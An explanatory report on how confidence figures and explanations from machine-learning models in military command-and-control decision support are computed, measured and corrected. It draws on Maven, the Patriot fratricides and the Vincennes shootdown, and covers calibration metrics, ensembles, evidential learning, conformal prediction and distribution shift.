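# Explanations and Calibrated Uncertainty in AI Decision Support for Military Command and Control

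## Command decisions and what an AI adviser must tell the people who make them

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. A decision support system is software that gives information or recommendations to the person making a decision. Armed forces now build such software around machine learning models, which derive their rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. The models label vehicles in drone video, merge reports from different sensors and help draft plans. Because some of their output is wrong, operators (everyone who uses the output, from the image analyst to the commander) need to know how likely a given output is to be wrong and what it is based on.

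### From sensor report to order

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and communication. US Army planning follows a seven-step procedure that runs from receiving a mission to issuing orders. The staff develop and analyse several candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one. A plan also has branches (contingency options in case events go differently) and sequels (the operation that follows, depending on how this one ends).

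Multidomain operations combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Their sensors belong to different services and often to different countries, and an adversary interferes with all of them. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes how information from these operations passes through a stack of layers. The bottom layer consists of the sources, which are physical sensors and reports that people write. Models in the next layer turn this raw material into entities, such as a truck at a particular place and time. A fusion layer combines the entities into an estimate of the current state of the world, which operators see as a shared map. The top layer predicts how that state will change. People contribute expert knowledge and judgment at the upper layers.

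Each layer takes the inferences of the one below as its input, so errors travel upward. A mislabelled truck becomes a wrong mark on the map and then a wrong premise in a plan. If the vision model gave its label a 60% chance of being right and the fusion software dropped that figure, the commander sees a mark that looks as certain as every other mark. McDowell and colleagues imagine planning software, which nobody has yet fielded, that generates courses of action with success probabilities and uncertainty estimates. Those figures could determine which plans a commander considers. In one of their fictional vignettes, a major under attack narrows three plans to two by expected success rate.

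### The Maven Smart System

The flagship US system of this kind, Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir stepped in. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a detailed public account that draws on Pentagon demonstrations, company documents and interviews in a recent book.

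In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. The software combines sources such as drone video, several types of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone feeds, and a yellow box appears on the screen around each potential target. Analysts review and validate the labels. An operator can then select a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through the sensors.

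Language models sit on top of this. Palantir supplies tools for analysing documents that users upload, building interactive assistants and writing small functions without code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models helping analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and taking in thousands of computer-vision detections to find patterns over time. The language model is then working from another model's uncertain output. The language model can also change while the interface stays the same, and what operators have learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one. Maven had been using Anthropic's Claude, but in the first half of 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and so required Pentagon vendors to remove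 Claude from their work for it. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Maven is also a core part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the wider US effort to connect sensors, commanders and allies across all domains. CJADC2 is a collection of linked capabilities rather than a single product. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that Maven would become a program of record because of its importance to CJADC2, which gives Maven a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CJADC2 is far from complete, and US government auditors reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding it.

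The public evidence for Maven concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that had more than 2,000. US forces also used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or quality of judgment, but gives no error rate for the labels or the rankings. Its description of the yellow box also includes no figure for how likely the label is to be right.

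### Calibration, uncertainty and reliance

Suppose the box did carry a figure, say 80%. The figure is useful if it is calibrated, which means that of all the boxes marked 80%, about 80 in every 100 turn out to be right. In general, for every stated confidence $p$,

$$P(\text{output correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a long run of outputs. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 boxes, about 80 will be correct, but the operator still does not know whether the box on the screen is one of them.

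The operator's best response also depends on where the doubt comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity, such as when two kinds of vehicle look the same at the image's resolution. More training data would not remove it, but a sharper picture might settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when the training data included no vehicles of this kind. More training data could reduce it, but a sharper picture may not help, and the operator does better to set the label aside and look for another source of information.

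An explanation is information about why a system produced an output. For an image, it might be a highlight over the part that most influenced the classification. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output, and an explanation can look sensible without being very faithful.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is accepting automated advice that one should have rejected, or missing what the automation missed, such as a launcher that the system never marked with a yellow box. Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that one should have accepted. Because these definitions depend on what the person should have done, a bad outcome alone does not show bias. Someone who acts on a well-founded confidence estimate of 95% can still be unlucky and face one of the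 5% of cases in which the advice is wrong.

### Why an operator might need both explanations and uncertainty

People usually learn where a tool fails by using it, and after enough cases they have a feel for which inputs it handles well. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that analysts in a military coalition formed in a hurry against a changing threat may never get that chance.

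1. Labelled data are scarce. An operation may collect a great deal of data, but nobody has the time or resources to clean and label it all for retraining.
2. The data change as the situation does. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use.
3. Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the AI and, through it, the people who decide.
4. Networks are slow and unreliable, so software has to run on low-power devices scattered near the front. Which services an analyst can reach depends on location, on the state of the network and on whose task has priority.

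Under the first three conditions, nobody can guarantee how well a model will perform. Under the fourth, the analyst works with unfamiliar tools, perhaps a coalition partner's. Some of the same researchers had drawn up a similar list a year earlier, with noisy and incomplete inputs instead of a weak network. Preece and Cerutti said there that such conditions are common in government work generally.

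Under these conditions, a tool's average accuracy in past tests is a poor guide to whether its current output is right. The analyst has to decide quickly how far to trust each output. Tomsett and colleagues call this rapid trust calibration, which means fitting one's trust to what the system deserves. It is close to appropriate reliance and distinct from the calibration of probabilities. If experience cannot guide the analyst, the output has to come with guidance, and Tomsett and colleagues propose an explanation and an estimate of uncertainty.

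The argument for explanations is that a vision model learns to sort vehicles by appearance, while the analyst wants to know how dangerous the enemy force is, and vehicles with very different capabilities can look much alike. An analyst who can see which visual features led to the label can judge whether those features have anything to do with the threat. The argument for uncertainty is that an explanation shows what the model has learned, but the analyst also needs to know when an input falls outside what it has learned.

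An example with camouflage shows how explanations and uncertainty estimates can work together. An analyst is watching an area through a forward camera, and a neural network classifies the enemy vehicles it captures. For one vehicle, the explanation highlights the camouflage pattern as the basis for the label. The analyst knows that this enemy paints any of several patterns on any vehicle, so the label rests on an irrelevant feature and may well be wrong. Another vehicle then appears in a pattern the enemy has only just introduced. No training image contained this pattern, and the model outputs high epistemic uncertainty, which gives the analyst reason not to trust the label.

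With only one kind of information, an analyst would let one of the two vehicles through. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst about the second vehicle. Its image lies so far outside the training data that the model's internal representation of it is meaningless, and an explanation based on that representation may be plausible but meaningless too. Tomsett and colleagues make this point, and their set-up also implies the converse, though they don't state it. The first vehicle wears a pattern well represented in the training data, so the model's epistemic uncertainty could be low even though its label is wrong, and an analyst who saw only the low uncertainty would have no reason to look closer.

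This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its authors call the scenario "somewhat contrived". For it to work, the highlighted patch must be what determined the label, but they note that some popular explanation methods fail basic sanity checks. The uncertainty must also rise when the new paint appears, but they concede that such estimates depend on the modeller's prior assumptions and are hard to validate. Finally, the analyst must know about the enemy's painting habits and have a moment to think about them.

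### Patriot and Vincennes

In two well-documented disasters, one crew relied too much on its system and the other too little. The systems, Patriot air defence and the Aegis combat system of the 1980s, followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning, but official inquiries recorded what the systems displayed and what the crews did with that information.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In the minute before launch, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer had classified the object by its flight profile and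 other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers an electronic challenge with a code. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

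The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. The board's summary describes a symbol but no measure of doubt attached to it. Even a crude one-line explanation, such as "descending, no IFF reply", would have shown how weak the grounds for the classification were. The crew might not have been able to do much with it, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

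According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had acted within the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules, the classification criteria and the training among the contributory factors.

Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that military investigators traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the system as well as its operators. It described the Patriot's protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about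 41,000 coalition sorties.

Those proportions change what a symbol on a screen is worth. The board's public summary gives no false-alarm rate, so assume for illustration that the computer recognises all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It then raises 41 false alarms, and

$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{missile symbol}) = \frac{9}{9 + 41} = 0.18.$$

The same computer would be right nearly every time during a missile barrage with few friendly aircraft about. Crews who had learned to trust it for that kind of war had no figure from which they could tell that they were in a different one. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. But holding fire also carries risks. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage.

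On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The ship's systems had correctly recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily until impact and sent only a Mode III code, the kind civil aircraft use. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

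The F-14 identification came from a reading matched to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, but the equipment picked up IFF replies only from within a set window, which did not follow a moving target by itself. The supervisor left that window on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A Mode II reply, a military code, then appeared on the supervisor's readout, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's central system never attached Mode II to the airliner's track, but the supervisor did, and the F-14 identification remained.

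The reported descent is harder to explain. Individual consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The four large screens used by the captain and senior officers could not show altitude in real time, so these officers relied on a voice circuit. On it, one increasingly agitated petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. The air-warfare officer passed this to the captain without checking the readout on the console in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they expect.

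Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The general who headed Central Command thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, since the aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, was still closing on the ship and had not answered any warnings. He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The investigating admiral said only that a captain who relied on the system's data alone might not have fired.

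The crew did not look at the computer's altitude reading, and the large screens did not show it. This was not quite algorithm aversion, because nobody aboard weighed the computer's altitude against the petty officer's and chose the petty officer's. The investigating admiral recommended that the Navy reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude, and find a way to make the IFF window follow the selected aircraft.

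## How a model's confidence is computed, measured and corrected

The percentage beside a label on a screen usually begins as a set of raw scores. Suppose a neural network sorts vehicles into three classes: launcher, truck and tank. For each image, its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a higher number favours that class. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

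$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Scores of 4 for launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for tank become 84%, 11% and 4%. The system displays "launcher" as its label and 84% as its confidence.

### Why the result need not be a true probability

Any match between a confidence of 84% and how often such labels are right has to come from training, because the softmax formula does not compare the two. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log \hat p$ over the training images, where $\hat p$ is the share that the network gave to the correct class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) described how this can make a network overconfident. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. On new images it makes more mistakes, but its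 confidence stays high.

In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on those images got worse. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen one with poorer probabilities. They also compared a small network of 1990s design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, though the researchers did not claim to have shown the cause.

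The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted this research. A developer therefore has to measure whether a given network is overconfident, rather than assume it either way.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because it depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 104, 102 and 101 give the same percentages as 4, 2 and 1. The percentages always total 100% across the classes the network was built for, so an image of a bus still gets percentages for launcher, truck and tank that add up to 100%.

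### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, developers run the model on labelled images that it did not train on. They group the outputs into bins by confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

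Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number, acc is the share that were right and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a test yields 200 outputs at 95% confidence, of which 170 are right, and 100 outputs at 70%, of which 65 are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{200}{300}\,|0.85 - 0.95| + \frac{100}{300}\,|0.65 - 0.70| \approx 0.083.$$

An operator who took the 95% at face value would expect 10 errors among those 200 labels and would meet 30.

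An error of that size is typical. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 19 reported any measure of calibration, and their median ECE was 0.08.

ECE depends on how the developer draws the bins. If a model produces 100 outputs at 90% confidence and 100 at 70%, with 80 right in each group, separate bins give an ECE of 0.10. One wide bin gives zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%. ECE is also unreliable on small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model produces 20 outputs at 80% confidence, chance alone will typically create a gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A unit with a few dozen labelled images from a new theatre could hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one. A bad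 bin can also go unnoticed among good ones, so for high-risk uses Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin.

A model can have a perfect ECE of zero and still not be useful. Suppose 60 of 200 vehicles are launchers, and a model gives every vehicle a 30% chance of being one. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the vehicles are launchers, but it cannot help an analyst decide which vehicle to look at. A second model gives 50 of the vehicles a 90% chance, and 45 of those are launchers. It gives the other 150 a 10% chance, and 15 of those are launchers. Its ECE is also zero, but an analyst would much prefer it because it separates the likely launchers from the unlikely ones.

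The Brier score separates the two. For a yes-or-no question it is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the vehicle is a launcher and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The model that always gives 30% scores 0.21, and the more discriminating one scores 0.09. With more than two classes, the score is the sum of the squared distances across all classes.

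A forecaster also cannot improve the expected score by shading the truth. If the real chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and the negative log-likelihood is another. The Brier score has to be read against the base rate, however. If only 1% of vehicles are launchers, a model that always gives 1% scores 0.0099, which looks superb and finds no launchers.

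### Four methods in outline

Developers have four common ways to get better figures than raw softmax output. The costs below follow Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Extra cost | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A trained network and held-out labelled images | The same label with a revised confidence | Almost none | Held-out images that resemble those in use |
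| Deep ensemble | Training data and several training runs | Averaged probabilities and a measure of disagreement | Several times the training and running cost | Networks that make different mistakes |
| Evidential learning | Training data, with a changed output layer and loss | Probabilities and a figure for ignorance | About that of one network | A loss that makes evidence track knowledge |
| Conformal prediction | Any trained model and held-out labelled images | A set of possible labels | Almost none | Held-out images and new ones that are interchangeable |

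### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a repair for networks that had already been through training. It divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the percentages unchanged, and a higher one brings them closer together. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that fitting usually yields a value above 1, because networks are commonly overconfident. At $T = 2$, the model's confidence that the vehicle with scores 4, 2 and 1 is a launcher drops from 84% to 63%. The classes stay in the same order, so the label and the model's accuracy don't change.

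To find $T$, the developer takes labelled images that the network did not train on and picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. If the model that produced the earlier 300 outputs, with an ECE of 0.083, was choosing between just two classes, the best temperature is about 1.67. It turns 95% into 85% and 70% into 62%, and the ECE on those outputs falls to 0.011. Some error remains because one temperature cannot fit both groups exactly, and 65% of the outputs now marked 62% are right. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant with one temperature per class, which can correct a model that is overconfident about launchers but not about trucks. This variant needs enough labelled launchers to fit the extra temperature.

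Temperature scaling still works on many current models. In the ultrasound review, 11 studies used it, and it cut ECE by a median of 56%. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested corrections of this kind, applied after training, on recent vision networks. The corrections improved calibration considerably on familiar kinds of image, but made almost no difference to one widely used design, the Swin Transformer. The fitted temperature may no longer be right when conditions change. Temperature scaling also does not show why confidence is low. A blurred truck and a vehicle of an unknown type can both receive a confidence of 63%.

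### Ensembles

A developer can sometimes distinguish those two cases with an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the usual version, the deep ensemble, in 2017. The developer trains $M$ networks on the same task, each from different random starting values, and gives every new image to all of them. The ensemble's probability for each class is the average of the members' probabilities. Ensembles commonly have five members, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that.

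Suppose the five members of an ensemble each estimate the probability that a vehicle is a launcher. For a blurred image, they all give 50%. For an image of an unfamiliar vehicle, they give 98%, 95%, 50%, 4% and 3%. The average is 50% in both cases, so an operator who saw only the average could not distinguish them. The identical estimates of 50% for the blurred image point to aleatoric uncertainty, while the widely spread estimates for the unfamiliar vehicle point to epistemic uncertainty.

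A standard formula puts numbers on this. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches 1 bit for an even choice between two classes:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $p_m$ is the output of member $m$, $\bar p$ is the average output and $I$ is the remainder. Both images have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, which is all aleatoric for the blurred image. For the unfamiliar vehicle, about 0.37 bits are aleatoric and about 0.63 are epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, since the same doubt can count as either kind depending on the model and its features.

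Their survey treats deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) also ranks them among the strongest baselines for calibration and for spotting unfamiliar inputs. But using an ensemble does not automatically improve calibration. In a recent benchmark in *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose from 80.7% for a single network to 82.2% for the ensemble, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.25. However, ECE worsened from 0.01 to 0.03, if their figures are read as fractions. Temperature scaling brought it back to 0.01.

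The rise probably comes from averaging the members' percentages, which can only flatten them, so an ensemble's average confidence never exceeds that of its members. If the members are already well calibrated and the ensemble is right more often than they are, its confidence will be too low. Lafage and colleagues again found that the ensemble was more accurate but less well calibrated than a single network in a second test, which involved labelling each pixel of driving scenes. They attributed that to the altered training images they had used.

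How well the confidence figures rank the images may be more useful to an operator. Suppose the software labels only the images it is most confident about, keeping the error rate on those to 5%, and passes the rest to a person. In the photograph test, a single network could label 64% of the images this way, and the ensemble 68%. The ensemble needs three times the computing for that modest gain, and the extra networks may not fit on a low-power device near the front.

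Monte Carlo dropout is one substitute that needs less computation. It runs a single network several times with different parts switched off at random, and treats the variation between runs as disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because the variants are too similar.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, tested whether such disagreement is the right size. If it is, the variance of the members' predictions should match the average squared distance between those predictions and the observed frequency. On simple yes-or-no tasks built from small photographs, dropout and a closely related method did well, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, did worst. This is consistent with the survey because Hoarau's images resembled the training data, leaving less for dropout to miss.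 On artificial data with known probabilities, the members of a deep ensemble disagreed most in slightly different places from where their errors were largest.

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If the training set labels decoys as launchers, five networks trained on it may each classify a decoy as a launcher with 98% confidence, and their measured epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

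### Evidential learning

Evidential deep learning is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass through one network. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir published the best-known version in 2018. Tomsett and colleagues, who included Kaplan, called the approach promising for coalition operations, partly because its output fits directly into subjective logic, a calculus for combining opinions from sources that deserve different degrees of trust.

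Instead of percentages, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, which is zero or more. From these it calculates

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S},$$

where $u$ is the ignorance. The evidence works like a count of past cases, with one extra case added for each class so that the network starts from an even split. Evidence of 8 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for tank gives $S = 9 + 2 + 1 = 12$, so $u = 3/12 = 0.25$, and the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. Evidence of 89, 19 and 9 gives exactly the same probabilities, but $S$ is 120 and the ignorance only 0.025. With no evidence at all, each class gets a third and the ignorance is 1. The method thus keeps the overall weight of support that softmax discards.

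The numbers $e_k + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. More evidence makes it narrower. The training loss rewards evidence for the right class, while a second term pushes the network towards assigning no evidence. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets the strength of this second term.

The main criticism is that this training does not make $u$ a measure of what the network has yet to learn. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a broad class of these methods it does not. In the common case, a network that fits its loss perfectly, with unlimited data, ends up on every familiar image with

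$$S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

This formula includes the developer's setting, $\lambda$, but not the amount of training data. With three classes and $\lambda = 1/9$, $S$ is 12 and the ignorance is 0.25, as in the example above, however many launchers the network trained on. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the ignorance would be 0.03. The original 2018 version uses a different loss that doesn't give such a simple formula, but its target doesn't depend on the amount of data either. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

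Other critics reach the same conclusion with different arguments. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that evidential models' uncertainty estimates did not match a reference distribution, roughly the spread of predictions from retraining the model on fresh samples of data. They concluded that the estimates are only relative. They may rank one image as more doubtful than another, but their size has no fixed meaning. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a proof that two models can reach exactly the same training loss with different epistemic uncertainties, so the loss alone cannot show which uncertainty is right.

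Defenders of evidential deep learning have mostly responded by narrowing their claims about $u$. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that $u$ does not vanish with more data. They argue that it measures distributional uncertainty, which is the spread of plausible class probabilities for one input when the network is taken as fixed. In their experiments, $u$ closely followed two other measures of distributional uncertainty as images became more corrupted, while the disagreement of an ensemble changed differently. This interpretation gives $u$ a clearer meaning, but it also means that $u$ does not include uncertainty about the network itself.

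*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) defends evidential learning on practical grounds, using it to model how people click on search results. The paper accepts the theoretical objections and treats the output as a useful rule of thumb. In theory, full training would shrink the distribution to a single point, but stopping training early and rewarding spread-out distributions prevent this in practice.

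The critics agree that the method can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues attribute its good results on this task to its resemblance to an existing detection technique, which trains a network to give high total scores to familiar images and low ones to unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues' revised version was better than earlier evidential methods at distinguishing the photographs it was trained to classify from pictures of house numbers.

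Operators can therefore reasonably use $u$ to choose which images to look at first, but a screen should not display it as "25% ignorant". A threshold that suits one system may also be wrong for a coalition partner's, where the developers chose a different $\lambda$. As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this did better than the classical evidential methods. It requires extra training during development, but the device in the field still runs only one network in a single pass.

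### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed before deep learning became common, replaces the single label with a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any underlying model, even a badly calibrated one.

The developer needs $n$ labelled images that the model did not train on, and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, here 10%. The simplest version has three steps.

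1. For each labelled image, calculate a score $s_i = 1 - \hat p(\text{true label})$. The score is high when the model gave the truth a low probability.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold $\hat q$ the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new image, output every label whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

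With 99 labelled images, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns an image 84% launcher, 11% truck and 4% tank, the set is {launcher}. If it assigns 48% launcher, 40% truck and 12% tank, the set is {launcher, truck}.

The guarantee, called coverage, is

$$P(\text{true label} \in \text{set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

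The guarantee rests on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled images and the new one could change places without affecting the probabilities. The new image's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking among the other 99. It has at least a 90% chance of landing at or below the 90th score, in which case the set contains the correct label. The same reasoning sets a minimum of nine labelled images for a 90% guarantee. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the set must include every label. If the new images come from different terrain, they are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

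The 90% is also an average over possible draws of the labelled images. A developer has only one draw, and with 99 images the coverage from that draw will often be a few points above or below 90%.

A poor model meets the guarantee by producing large sets. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) therefore measures uncertainty by the size of the set, which is ideally small for easy images and larger for hard ones. The ultrasound review found that the sets grew on poor-quality frames. Researchers also use set size to compare models. *JUCAL* (2026) tested several ways of calibrating image and text classifiers. All the methods reached about the same coverage after the conformal step, so they differed in the size of their sets.

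The coverage guarantee applies to all classes together, so coverage for a particular class can be much lower. Suppose a sensor records 900 trucks and 100 launchers, and the sets contain the true label for 860 of the trucks but only 40 of the launchers. Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the guaranteed 90%, yet the set omits the correct label for 60 of the 100 launchers. A developer can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each class, but that requires enough labelled examples of each, and the most dangerous vehicles often have the fewest pictures.

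Coverage is also not guaranteed for any particular case. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 500 contain a single label and 500 contain all three, so the three-label sets always include the true label. If 400 of the single-label sets are right, overall coverage is again 90%, but an operator who acts only when the system names one vehicle is relying on answers that are right 80% of the time.

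## Why confidence figures fail in new terrain and against a deceiving enemy

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new images will resemble the old labelled ones. That assumption can fail when an army moves to a new theatre. Military vehicles may be rarer there, or look different because of fog, forest or a new camera. A shape that used to indicate a real launcher may also now be a dummy that the enemy has parked in a field.

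In the usual notation, $x$ is the image and $y$ the true class.

| What changes | What a correction can hold fixed | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| How common each class is, $P(y)$ | How each class looks, $P(x \mid y)$ | Label shift |
| How the images look, $P(x)$ | What a given image means, $P(y \mid x)$ | Covariate shift |
| What a given image means, $P(y \mid x)$ | Nothing in general | Concept shift |

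Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) write in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that reasoning about uncertainty in a new setting is hopeless without some information about the type of shift. A real operation may involve all three types at once.

### When military vehicles become rarer

Suppose developers calibrate a detector in an area where half the vehicles are military. When an image shows a long vehicle under a canvas cover, the detector assigns 90% confidence that it is military. If 18% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones look like this, then among 1,000 vehicles, 90 military and 10 civilian ones will match, so the 90% figure is correct.

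The army then takes the detector to an area where one vehicle in twenty is military. Of 1,000 vehicles, 50 are military, and 9 of them look like this. So do 19 of the 950 civilian ones. Only 9 of the 28 vehicles that look like this are therefore military, or about 32%, but the screen still shows 90%. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003, when most of the aircraft around them were friendly.

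The correction multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share $q(y)$ to its old share $p(y)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_k P_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\, q(k)/p(k)}.$$

It assumes that the 18% and the 2% still hold, which they won't if local farmers put canvas covers on their lorries. It also assumes that the old 90% was correct and that every class appeared in the training data, because multiplying a share of zero still gives zero.

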